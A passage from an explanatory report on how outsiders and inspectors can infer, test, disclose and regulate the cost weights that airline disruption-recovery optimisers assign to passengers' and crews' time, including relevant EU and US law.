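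The cancellation model produces a very different result. Cancelling an otherwise average flight with no assigned delay would have to save 2,801 minutes on other flights for the airline to be as likely to cancel it as not.

Xiong attributes the gap largely to inertia. In ordinary operations, a dispatcher can leave the schedule alone, and cancelling a flight means reassigning slots and rebooking passengers. An airline that proposes a trade has already decided to change something. Airlines also presumably propose trades when cancelling is unusually worthwhile, so 106 minutes may be too low for a typical cancellation. The 2,801-minute figure probably reflects dispatchers' reluctance to act as well as the airline's priorities.

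Xiong and Hansen (2009), in *Value of Flight Cancellation and Cancellation Decision Modeling*, had also inferred the value of a cancellation from delay savings. The industry slides *Updating airline cancellation costs and customer disruption* (2014) give their estimate as 165.9 minutes and list cancellation cost estimates from $1,765 to $16,926. Because these cost estimates differ by a factor of almost ten, even a rough estimate from actual decisions is a useful check.

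### Finding weights that make the chosen plan best

Inverse optimisation starts from the airline's plan and looks for weights under which no feasible alternative would have been better. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, a survey of the method, express the condition as an inequality. If $\hat{x}$ is the chosen plan and *X* is the set of feasible plans, the weights *p* and *c* must satisfy:

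$$Z(\hat{x};\,p,c) \le Z(x;\,p,c) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

In the invented example, the formula is *Z* = *M* + *pH* + *cW*, where *p* is the weight on a passenger-hour and *c* the weight on an extra crew-hour. If the airline chooses the delay plan, the inequality becomes:

$$12{,}000 + 240p + 30c \le 6{,}000 + 480p, \quad \text{so} \quad p \ge 25 + \frac{c}{8}$$

Using the earlier break-even formula in reverse, we can infer that *p* is at most 25 + *c*/8 if the airline chooses the cancel plan, and at least that much if it rejects it. One decision leaves a wide range of possible weights. An airline that rejects the cancel plan might value passengers' time at 26 euros an hour and crews' at nothing, or passengers' at 100 and crews' at 500.

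Suppose the airline chose the delay plan, and a week later faces another choice:

| | Cancel plan | Delay plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the airline | 4,000 euros | 6,000 euros |
| Passenger delay | 50 people × 6 hours = 300 hours | 200 people × 1 hour = 200 hours |
| Extra crew duty | none | 10 people × 2 hours = 20 hours |

This time it cancels the flight. The inequality is 4,000 + 300*p* ≤ 6,000 + 200*p* + 20*c*, which gives *p* ≤ 20 + *c*/5. Both decisions must fit the same weights:

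| Crew weight *c* | Lowest *p*, from the first decision | Highest *p*, from the second decision | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 25 euros | 20 euros | No |
| 40 euros | 30 euros | 28 euros | No |
| 120 euros | 40 euros | 44 euros | Yes |
| 200 euros | 50 euros | 60 euros | Yes |

The ranges first meet when *c* is about 67 euros and *p* is about 33 euros. The outsider can therefore conclude that the airline gives crews' time some weight beyond overtime pay, and that it values a crew-hour at no less than two passenger-hours but fewer than eight.

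The second decision helps because its delay plan saves five passenger-hours per crew-hour, compared with eight in the first. If the ratio had been eight every time, an outsider could not have inferred that *c* was above zero, even from a hundred decisions. The outsider needs decisions with different trade-offs, but an airline with a regular timetable may face similar trade-offs every week.

### When no weights fit exactly

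An airline's decisions are rarely perfectly consistent with a single set of weights, so newer methods find the weights that fit those decisions best. For each decision, they calculate how much worse the chosen plan scores than the best available one, and they choose the weights that minimise the total shortfall.

Suppose the outsider wrongly assumes that the airline gives crews' time no weight. The first decision then implies that *p* is at least 25 euros, and the second that it is at most 20. Setting *p* to 25 euros makes the second decision look like a 500-euro mistake, while setting it to 20 makes the first look like a 1,200-euro mistake. The method therefore picks 25 euros and treats the remaining discrepancy as a small error by the airline, although it arises because the formula leaves out crews.

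Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, criticises existing methods because they produce such compromise weights when the observed decisions are not the best possible. Kitaoka instead looks for weights that lead to plans better than the observed ones in every respect. Those weights would help an airline improve its software, but they would not necessarily show an outsider what the airline valued.

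Applications to airline recovery are hard to find, but *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products. It estimated the weights on seven possible aims from 50 past production plans and tested them on another 20. The estimated weight on the cost of holding stock, the only cost the company could readily express in money, was zero. An expert planner confirmed that planners never calculate it explicitly.

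The planner agreed with nine of the researchers' 11 conclusions but rejected, for example, the conclusion that planners balanced idle time against stock levels. Planners almost never idle the plant on purpose, but the past plans contained a few short gaps that nobody could explain, and the method treated these as deliberate. An airline's records would cause the same problem if they included cancellations due to sick pilots without giving the reason.

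The other rejected conclusion was that planners cared more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start. The result reversed once Dixit and colleagues let the weights vary over the planning period. Dow also gave them the constraints and someone who could point out mistakes, which an outsider studying an airline would lack.

### Constraints, overrides and old habits

The conclusion that the invented airline values its crews' time follows only if the second delay plan was feasible. If two extra hours would have taken the crew past its duty limit, the airline had to cancel. The second inequality then no longer applies and *c* could be zero, so the outsider would have mistaken a legal limit for concern about crews.

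A constraint missing from the data can also make an airline seem indifferent to its passengers. During IndiGo's mass cancellations in 2025, a model without data on rested pilots might have yielded a near-zero estimate of the value the airline put on its passengers' time. Xiong faced a milder form of this problem because the databases did not include crew assignments, aircraft assignments or standby resources.

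Some researchers also try to infer the constraints, as in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025). In log transport, *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026) compares the software's plans with those that planners carried out, and treats the differences as evidence of constraints missing from the software. This seems promising for airlines, whose controllers also change plans by hand, but it requires both versions of the plan, and an outsider usually sees only the final one.

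Because controllers can override the software, an implied weight describes the airline's whole decision process. The whole process is arguably what matters to passengers, who are stranded whether the software or a controller made the decision. But the weight does not show whether the airline should change a number in its optimiser or the instructions it gives its controllers.

Outsiders can recover only the ratios between weights, since only the ratios affect which plan the optimiser selects. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) describes the objectives that fit a set of decisions as a cone, which means their overall scale stays unknown. In the invented example, the results are in euros only because the outsider knows what each plan cost the airline. Without those costs, the outsider couldn't tell a high weight on passengers' time from a low weight on money. Setting every weight to zero would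 fit any decision, because all plans would tie, so researchers have to rule that out in advance.

An airline's weights can also change over time. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) notes that many methods still assume a fixed objective. Xiong's data come from 2006, before the US tarmac rule gave airlines a new reason to cancel flights, so the estimates are a poor guide to what airlines do now. Using only recent decisions reduces this problem but leaves less data.

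Weights are also hard to infer from rare decisions. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) describes a test of inverse reinforcement learning, a related method for inferring goals from a sequence of decisions. Researchers used it to predict decisions about ground delay programmes at San Francisco and Newark. The method was poor at predicting when a programme would start or be cancelled, which happens relatively rarely. Air traffic managers make those decisions, but airlines' decisions to cancel flights are also fairly rare.

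### The data outsiders can use

Data on flights are much better than data on the people aboard them. The table shows the main sources that researchers have used.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | Delay and cancellation records for individual flights; an archive of slots and schedule changes during ground delay programmes | Records detailed enough to follow individual aircraft from flight to flight |
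| Passengers | Monthly totals by airline, route and aircraft type; a quarterly sample of 10 per cent of tickets | Airlines' own bookings |
| Crews | Artificial schedules, because the real ones are confidential | Airlines' own schedules, as in KLM's tests |

The US archive is unusually useful because it contains updates every five minutes, so a researcher can see the delay an airline faced when it made its decision. Final delays would not show this, because the decision affects them.

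The US ticket sample does not identify individual flights, so Xiong had to use average seat and passenger numbers and had no count of the people on each flight who would miss a connection. Barnhart and colleagues can estimate that count, but any error in the estimate would carry over into the implied weight.

An outsider could use European flight records to estimate how airlines trade cancellations against minutes of delay. To estimate the weight airlines put on a passenger-hour of delay, the outsider would need booking data. Without records of claims, the outsider would also struggle to separate an airline's concern for passengers from the compensation it expects to pay, because both give it a reason to avoid long delays.

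In both places, the most important missing information is about the plans airlines did not choose. To work out what was feasible, an outsider would need to know which reserve crews and spare aircraft were available, how close each crew was to its duty limit, and which alternatives the optimiser proposed. Airlines have good reasons to withhold some of this, including competition and employees' privacy. A regulator could examine it confidentially or publish it after a delay, with crews' names removed.

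### Does an implied weight prove intent?

An airline whose decisions imply a low weight on some passengers' time may never have chosen that weight. Those decisions could also result from an old default setting, a shortage of staff, or dispatchers who were too busy to look for a better plan.

Even a clear result can fit several motives. Xiong found that airlines were more likely to cancel flights into their hubs than flights to other airports. An airline might do this because it can make better use of the vacated slots, because replacement crews are easier to find at a hub, or because connecting passengers are better off stranded at home than halfway through their journey. All three motives would produce the same coefficient, although only the last is about passengers' welfare rather than mainly the airline's convenience.

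Weights can also be inferred from political maps. Iowa's legislature rejected one map of congressional districts from an independent commission and accepted another. Smith and Boutilier (2024), in *Gap-gradient methods for solving generalized mixed integer inverse optimization*, estimated how much weight equal populations, compact districts and fairness between the parties had in each map. For the accepted map, all the weight fell on equal populations. Smith and Boutilier take this as support for the view that nobody deliberately drew the map to favour the Republicans.

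However, the accepted map improved population balance by only 16 per cent, while a standard measure of partisan unfairness rose by 372 per cent. The largest deviation from the ideal district size fell from 63 people to 53, a tiny change in districts of almost 800,000. In another analysis, which allowed population differences of up to 0.5 per cent, the map's partisan effect was unusual enough to suggest deliberate manipulation. The verdict therefore depended on whether the analyst sought to make populations as equal as possible or only required them to stay within a limit.

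An airline could defend itself in the same way. If it keeps cancelling flights to one small town to save a few minutes of delay elsewhere, an outsider may find that its decisions fit an objective that minimises flight delay and has no term that singles out the town. That would be some evidence against deliberate discrimination, but the people in the town would still have lost their flights for very little benefit to anyone else.

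Whether intent matters depends on what the airline is being held accountable for. It would be unfair to accuse managers of deliberately sacrificing passengers when a hidden crew duty limit could overturn the estimate behind the accusation. But an airline is responsible for how it runs its operations, including settings nobody has reviewed, so a regulator can ask for an explanation without proof of intent.

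An implied weight is strong enough evidence to justify asking the airline for an explanation. The airline has the data missing from the estimate and can show that the plan that looked better was illegal or impossible, or that the estimate is out of date. Someone with access to the system could check the airline's answer directly. If the airline confirms the weight and keeps using it, the airline can no longer say that nobody chose that weight.

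## Stating, testing and enforcing the weights

An inspector with access to an airline's software can read its weights and rerun its decisions. This removes much of the uncertainty in estimates made without such access, provided the inspector gets more than a list of weights.

### What an inspector needs

| Record | What the inspector could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Objective function, term by term | Losses that the formula leaves out |
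| Weights, with their units and dates | The rate at which the airline trades one party's time for another's |
| Constraints | Plans that the software may not choose at any weight |
| Solving order | Passengers whom the software considers only after it has fixed the flights |
| Stopping rule | Choices that depend on when the search ended |
| Log of changes and overrides | A weight that someone altered for one afternoon, or a plan that controllers replaced |

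The weights are not enough because, as KLM's tests showed, different search methods can cancel very different numbers of flights with the same weights.

The inspector also needs a copy of the data that controllers had when they made each decision, including forecasts, bookings and reserve crews. Airlines may not keep this data now, so a regulator would have to require them to in advance.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, suggests that authorities overseeing AI ask similar questions about which decisions a system may influence, whether people can realistically perform their role in abnormal operations, and what documents, audit access and test evidence the authorities need. EASA wrote these questions with safety in mind, but they apply equally well to the weights.

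### Rerunning old disruptions

The simplest test is to change a weight and see who gains and who loses:

1. The inspector picks past disruptions at random and adds the worst few days of the year.
2. The inspector restores the data from the time of each decision. Using the delays that actually followed would judge the software on information it did not have.
3. The software runs with its recorded weights and should reproduce its original plan. A search that involves chance needs several runs.
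4. The inspector changes one weight, leaves everything else alone and runs the software again.
5. For each group, the inspector records the change in cancellations, hours of delay, extra work and cost.

Suppose the invented airline values a passenger-hour of delay at 40 euros and an extra crew-hour at 110 euros on top of overtime pay. These weights fit both decisions in the previous section, where the airline delayed two flights and, a week later, cancelled one. The table gives totals for the two days.

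| Passenger weight | Crew weight | First day | A week later | Passenger-hours | Extra crew-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 euros | 110 euros | Delay | Cancel | 540 | 30 | 16,000 euros |
| 32 euros | 110 euros | Cancel | Cancel | 780 | 0 | 10,000 euros |
| 48 euros | 110 euros | Delay | Delay | 440 | 50 | 18,000 euros |
| 40 euros | 0 euros | Delay | Delay | 440 | 50 | 18,000 euros |

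Changing the passenger weight by a fifth in either direction reverses one of the two decisions. Official values of leisure time differ by a factor of seven, so the 40 euro figure is not precise enough to settle these cases. If similar changes also reversed decisions across hundreds of disruptions, the airline should warn its controllers when a plan only narrowly beats the alternative.

If doubling the passenger weight changes almost nothing, the constraints or the solving order probably determine the schedule, and arguing about the weight is a waste of time.

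### Plotting the plans worth considering

A plan is on the Pareto frontier if no available plan is better for one party without being worse for another. To find the frontier, the inspector has the software generate many plans, deletes those that fail this test against the others, and plots the rest. The airline's chosen plan should be among those plotted.

Suppose the airline had three further options on the first day. It could buy seats with a competitor for 16 of the 60 passengers, at 250 euros each, so that they arrive 3 hours late instead of 8. It could use a reserve crew for the delayed flights, or it could cancel the larger flight instead of the smaller one.

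| Plan | Cost | Passenger-hours | Extra crew-hours | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the smaller flight | 6,000 euros | 480 | 0 | Yes |
| Cancel it and buy 16 seats elsewhere | 10,000 euros | 400 | 0 | Yes |
| Delay both flights | 12,000 euros | 240 | 30 | Yes |
| Delay both with a reserve crew | 16,000 euros | 240 | 0 | Yes |
| Cancel the larger flight | 14,000 euros | 1,440 | 0 | No |

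If the airline had cancelled the larger flight, it would have spent more money and delayed people longer. The inspector could object to that without taking a view on what an hour of delay is worth. The airline might still have a good reason, such as a constraint missing from the records.

The plan with 16 bought seats is on the frontier, but the optimiser would not choose it under any weights. Cancelling outright has a lower total than this plan if a passenger-hour is worth less than 50 euros, and the reserve-crew plan does if it is worth more than 37.50. Minimising a weighted sum can miss reasonable compromises like this one, but the inspector can find them by capping some losses and minimising another. Here, the plan with the bought seats is the cheapest one with at most 400 passenger-hours and no extra crew work.

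Controllers could use the same plot on the day of a disruption. Rodrigues and colleagues say their system produces a short list of workable options and shows the trade-offs between them. The method becomes less useful as the number of groups grows, because almost every plan is then the best one for some group.

### Swapping cabins and loyalty tiers

To test whether status affects who waits, the inspector swaps the cabin, fare or loyalty tier of two groups of passengers but leaves their journeys unchanged. The software then replans the flights and reallocates the seats, and the inspector counts the people whose delay has changed. In an earlier version of the invented example, swapping the business and leisure passengers changed whether the smaller flight operated.

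Some passengers have paid for priority, so a change in the plan does not prove wrongdoing. But the airline should be able to say how much priority they get and where it disclosed this to other passengers. If the airline claims to weight all passengers equally and the plan still changes, fares must enter the formula in some other way, perhaps through expected refunds or lost future business.

The swap test can also miss unfairness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software did not use race as an input, so swapping patients' race would not have changed their scores. But among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software predicted the cost of care instead of illness, and less money was spent on Black patients because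 access to care was unequal. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

An airline may have the same problem if it uses its own costs to measure passengers' losses. Suppose 80 per cent of the passengers entitled to compensation claim it on one route and 20 per cent on another. An optimiser that counts only the expected payments will treat stranding four people on the second route as equal to stranding one on the first.

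The inspector can look for this using Obermeyer and colleagues' method, comparing how much passengers actually lose when the formula assigns them the same cost. Missed events are harder to compare than hours of delay.

### Pricing the crew limits

The last test estimates the shadow price of each crew limit:

1. The inspector lists the days on which a crew limit ruled out a plan with a lower total.
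2. The software plans those days again with the limit loosened by, say, 30 minutes. This happens only on paper. It is more reliable than using the solver's own shadow prices.
3. The inspector divides the improvement by the extra crew-hours in the new plan.
4. The inspector adds the crew weight that the formula already charges for each of those hours.

The fourth step is easy to forget. In the earlier example with a cap on extra crew work, the shadow price was 120 euros an hour when crew time had no weight. With a weight of 110 euros an hour, each additional delay plan improves the objective by only 300 euros and uses 30 crew-hours, so the shadow price falls to 10 euros an hour. Someone who saw only that figure might think the cap hardly matters. Adding the weight back gives 120 euros, which is still the value of another crew-hour to the airline and its passengers.

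Airlines should report these figures by crew base and by month, so that an average does not hide a lasting shortage at one airport. Because airlines could use high figures to lobby for longer duty days, they should also report the number of reserve crews at each base.

### A one-page disclosure

Few passengers or crew members would read an inspector's file, but most could follow a single page. The invented airline's might look like this:

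| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The software proposes delays, cancellations and reassignments. A controller decides. |
| The airline's money | Counts euro for euro, including overtime pay but not compensation |
| Passengers | 40 euros for each hour late at the final destination, for every cabin, fare and loyalty tier |
| Crews | 110 euros for each hour beyond the planned duty, in addition to overtime pay |
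| Exchange rate | One extra crew-hour counts as 2.75 passenger-hours |
| Not counted | Carbon emissions, people waiting at the destination, onward trips booked separately |
| Fixed limits | Duty, rest and maintenance rules. There is no maximum delay for passengers. |
| Method | Plans aircraft, crews and passengers together and stops after 3 minutes |
| Example | With one aircraft short, the software would make 240 people an hour late and keep ten crew members 3 hours longer, to avoid making 60 people 8 hours late. It would cancel instead if the passenger weight were below 38.75 euros or the crew weight above 120. |
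| Last three months | 212 disruptions. Controllers changed 31 of the proposed plans. |
| Last change | Crew weight raised from 0 to 110 euros on 1 March, after talks with the unions |

The example is probably the most useful entry, because readers can disagree with it without knowing what an objective function is. The list of things not counted is uncomfortable to publish, but people who have no standing can use it to see where to direct a complaint.

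A real page would also need to include results, such as the average and longest delays on small routes, because a high passenger weight does not guarantee good results.

### Who should choose the weights?

Publishing the weights invites people to dispute them. In *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges*, Coyle and Weller (2020) argued that because users have to specify what a machine-learning system optimises, explaining the system forces policy-makers to be explicit about values and trade-offs they could previously leave vague. They expected that public debate about the weights might become necessary. They also warned that technical explanations often work only when the organisation using the system is trustworthy and accountable.

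Their argument also applies to airlines, except that passengers cannot remove an airline's weights the way voters can remove a government. There are four plausible ways to choose the weights.

**The airline** knows its costs, network and spare capacity, and it can correct a bad weight quickly. Because it pays for its decisions, it has a reasonable claim to decide how to spend its own money, but a much weaker claim to decide what other people's time is worth. Competition only partly constrains the weights it chooses.

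A regulator could set the same weights for every airline. This would stop airlines from gaining an advantage by ignoring passengers, and would make inspections simpler. But official values of time are poorly suited to severe disruptions, and a regulator may take years to update them. A minimum passenger weight would be safer than an exact one, since airlines could still choose a higher one.

**Crews can bargain** over the crew weight through their unions. They know what a third late night in a row is like, and they can trade a higher weight against pay or days off. However, passengers have no say in the agreement. In the invented example, the optimiser cancels the smaller flight, which has 60 passengers, if the crew weight is above 120 euros. The agreed weight also depends on bargaining power, so crews with a weak union may get a low weight even if they are just as tired as other crews.

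**Passengers can state their preferences** in a survey. They should answer before they know which flight they will be on, so that they cannot simply favour their own. In the invented example, the cancel plan gives each of the 240 passengers a 1 in 4 chance of arriving 8 hours late. The delay plan makes everyone an hour late and costs 6,000 euros more, or 25 euros per passenger. The survey could ask passengers whether they would pay 25 euros to swap a 1 in 4 chance of an 8-hour delay for a certain 1-hour delay.

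The swap saves each person an average of one hour, so someone who minds every hour equally will agree if an hour is worth more than 25 euros to them, the same break-even weight as before. People who dread an 8-hour delay can agree even if they would pay less than 25 euros to avoid a single hour. A constant weight per hour cannot represent that preference.

In surveys, people answer hypothetical questions carelessly, poorer passengers offer less for the same relief, and frequent flyers are easier to reach than people who fly once a year. Asking people to choose between two delays of equal cost avoids the income problem but doesn't produce a value in euros. Passengers also shouldn't set the weight given to crew, because they don't bear the fatigue.

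The best arrangement is probably for passengers' answers to inform the passenger weight, for crews to bargain over theirs, and for the law to set minimum protections for both. But setting the weights separately can produce an exchange rate between passenger and crew costs that nobody intended. Before adopting the weights, the airline should use them to run the optimiser on past disruptions and show both groups the results.

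### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. They cover a recovery optimiser only if it legally counts as AI and has a purpose that the Act classifies as high-risk, and it is uncertain whether it meets either condition.

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, and mention optimising a cost function as one kind of objective an AI system can have. But they exclude systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, even when machine learning supplies the search strategy, and classical heuristics, which apply predefined rules instead of learning from data. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* points out the tension between excluding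 optimisation and using a cost function as an example.

On this reading, the Act may well not cover integer programming or simulated annealing, and may not cover reinforcement learning that only guides a search, but it would cover a language-model agent. It could therefore exclude software whose weights anyone with access could read, even if it makes the same decisions about the same passengers as the agent.

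The Act's list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, which include managing workers but not rescheduling passengers. Software for managing workers is high-risk if its purpose is to make decisions that affect the terms of someone's work, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain what falls within these categories, and the table applies the guidelines to crews.

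| What the software does | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Picks crews by licence, location and availability | No |
| Ranks crews by punctuality or by how often they accept extra work | Yes |
| Extends one duty within the agreed terms | No |
| Significantly changes a crew member's regular hours | Yes |
| Measures fatigue with body sensors, purely for safety | No |
| Uses the same measurements to judge performance | Possibly |

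Most recovery optimisers described in the research literature would fall in the "No" rows, because they choose crews by neutral criteria. An airline could move its optimiser out of those rows without much thought, for example by training it to call the pilots who usually say yes. That might spare reluctant colleagues, but it would concentrate tiring work on a few people.

Having a controller approve each plan does not change the classification. The European Commission looks at what the system is for, and treats a decision as the system's if the person who approves it relies significantly on the output. It also assesses connected modules together, including AI agents that coordinate, so an airline could not avoid the rules by putting its crew ranking in a separate program.

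None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules for the listed uses, which include employment, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, so the boundaries in the table could still change.

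### Data protection and aviation law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human review and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

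Article 22 fits some recovery decisions better than others. Cancelling a flight affects everyone on board, so it is hard to describe as a decision about one person. Giving tonight's last seat to a gold-card holder is easier to describe that way, especially if software rebooks people automatically. Whether arriving a day late is "similarly significant" probably depends on what the passenger missed.

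Having a person quickly approve the optimiser's decisions may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In a 2025 Austrian case, it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A passenger might therefore learn why someone else got the seat, but the explanation would not reveal how the airline decided to cancel the flight.

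EASA is writing rules for AI in aviation, partly to implement the AI Act. Its first proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation.

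*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey that asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, including one that assigns crew members to flights. Respondents strongly favoured regulation in all eight cases, and two thirds found at least one case unacceptable. Their reasons included data protection, threats to their profession and perceived unfairness.

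But EASA's approach may not cover the weights. EASA suggests that a tool used by an airline may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Crew control and dispatch already check that a recovery plan is legal and safe. These checks cover the constraints, so a plan can pass them all even if the optimiser gives passengers' time no weight. EASA's themes include fairness, but mainly for systems that influence safety or use sensitive data, so it is more likely to examine software's effects on tired crews than on stranded passengers.

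In the United States, federal law lets the Department of Transportation investigate and stop unfair or deceptive practices by airlines. Under the department's rules, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that harm is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The department does not have to prove intent, so an airline could not defend a harmful weight by saying nobody chose it. The department can also demand reports from airlines and inspect their records.

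These powers look broad enough to cover a recovery optimiser, though using them against a weight would be new. The unfairness test compares harms with benefits, so the airline could reply that cancelling one small flight protected hundreds of other passengers. A deception case would be simpler, because an airline that advertised "passengers first" would struggle to explain why it gave their delays a weight of zero. An undisclosed low weight would be harder to challenge, which is a reason to require disclosure.

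### Secrets, cheating and moving targets

An airline can publish the ratio it uses to weigh passengers' time against crews' time, with a few examples, and give its detailed cost tables only to the regulator. Airlines will object that their weights are trade secrets. That objection has some force for the cost tables, since a competitor could use them to work out which routes are barely profitable, but much less for the ratio. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice took a similar approach to secrecy, requiring the company to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

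Airlines could also tune their software to a published set of test scenarios, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Testing on real disruptions chosen at random makes this harder. So does comparing the test results with the log of live decisions, because the two will differ if an airline behaves well only in tests.

An airline may reasonably want to change its weights from day to day. It may, for example, raise its penalty for cancellations before Christmas, when later flights have few free seats. But software that works out the rebookings already counts those longer waits, so a higher penalty would count some of them twice. If the airline does need to vary a weight, it can publish the range and the rule for moving within it. The log has to record small changes too, because in the invented example, lowering the passenger weight from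 40 to 38 euros for one afternoon would be enough to cancel the flight.

### When there is no formula to read

A language-model agent may recommend a plan without a fixed objective. If it passes the problem to a conventional solver, an inspector can read the weights it supplied for that run, as long as the airline logs them. If it compares the options itself, the inspector has to infer the weights from its choices.

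This is easier than inferring an airline's weights from its flight records, because the inspector writes the scenarios and knows every constraint in them. The invented example can serve as the starting point:

1. The inspector removes the extra crew work from the delay plan, then raises that plan's cost step by step until the agent cancels the flight instead.
2. Suppose the agent switches when the delay plan costs 9,600 euros more than cancelling. The delay plan saves 240 passenger-hours, so the implied passenger weight is 9,600 ÷ 240 = 40 euros.
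3. The inspector restores the 30 extra crew-hours and repeats the search. Suppose the agent now switches at 6,300 euros.
4. The crew's extra work has lowered the acceptable cost by 3,300 euros, so the implied crew weight is 3,300 ÷ 30 = 110 euros.
5. The inspector repeats the test with the options in a different order, with different wording, and with other numbers of passengers.

A formula would give the same weights each time, but an agent might switch at 9,600 euros in one run and 7,000 in the next, or give passengers more weight when the description mentions a family. This variation is itself a finding, since the wording of a message should not change how passengers in identical situations are treated.

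Test scenarios cover only the situations that the inspector thought of, and the agent may handle a storm with 300 cancelled flights quite differently from a choice between two plans. A new version of the model can also make last month's results obsolete. Many agents explain their recommendations, as Ryan reports of Jeppesen ForeFlight's agent. These explanations help a controller spot errors, but even a fluent explanation may not give the actual reason for a recommendation, so the inspector should rely on the agent's choices.

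In the Brookings article *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Coyle says that accountability for complex systems of this kind will nearly always depend on monitoring results afterwards. She adds that organisations do surprisingly little of this monitoring, even for ordinary policies. A simpler option is for an airline to let the agent gather information and talk to controllers, but require it to use a conventional optimiser with published weights to make the decision.

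### Regulating weights, outcomes or prices

Instead of controlling the weights, a regulator could limit the disruption to passengers or make the airline pay for it.

| | Minimum weight | Limit on outcomes | Price on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Count each passenger-hour at 40 euros or more | Nobody arrives more than 12 hours late | Pay each passenger 40 euros for every hour late |
| Access to the software | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
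| Effect of one more minute | Small | None, until it breaks the limit | Small |
| Likely way around it | A solving order that makes the weight irrelevant | Blaming events outside the airline's control | Making claims difficult |
| Do passengers receive money? | No | No | Yes |

For an airline that counts only its own costs, a price of 40 euros an hour has the same effect as a weight of 40 euros. In the invented example, with no crew weight, either one brings the cancel plan to 25,200 euros and the delay plan to 21,600 euros. If the airline already uses a weight of 40 euros and leaves it unchanged when the price is added, each hour counts as 80 euros.

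A price for every hour of delay also gives an airline a reason to hire reserve crews and keep a spare aircraft, which are decisions outside the scope of recovery software. A shortage of either does more damage on a bad day than a poorly chosen weight. Southwest's collapse in 2022 would have gone much the same way with any weights. Existing European compensation for delays is a cruder version of this price because it starts only at three hours.

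However, prices work badly for harms that money cannot make acceptable, such as flying with an exhausted crew, so duty limits should stay. Prices also do little for people who never claim compensation.

Rules on weights are therefore most useful for harms that limits and prices do not cover, such as fatigue below the legal limit and repeated cancellations on the same small route. Even for these harms, requiring airlines to publish their weights and submit to tests seems wiser than dictating the numbers. A regulator that imposes a passenger weight of 40 euros shares responsibility for the results, and an airline that kept cancelling the same town's flights could truthfully say it had used the official figure.
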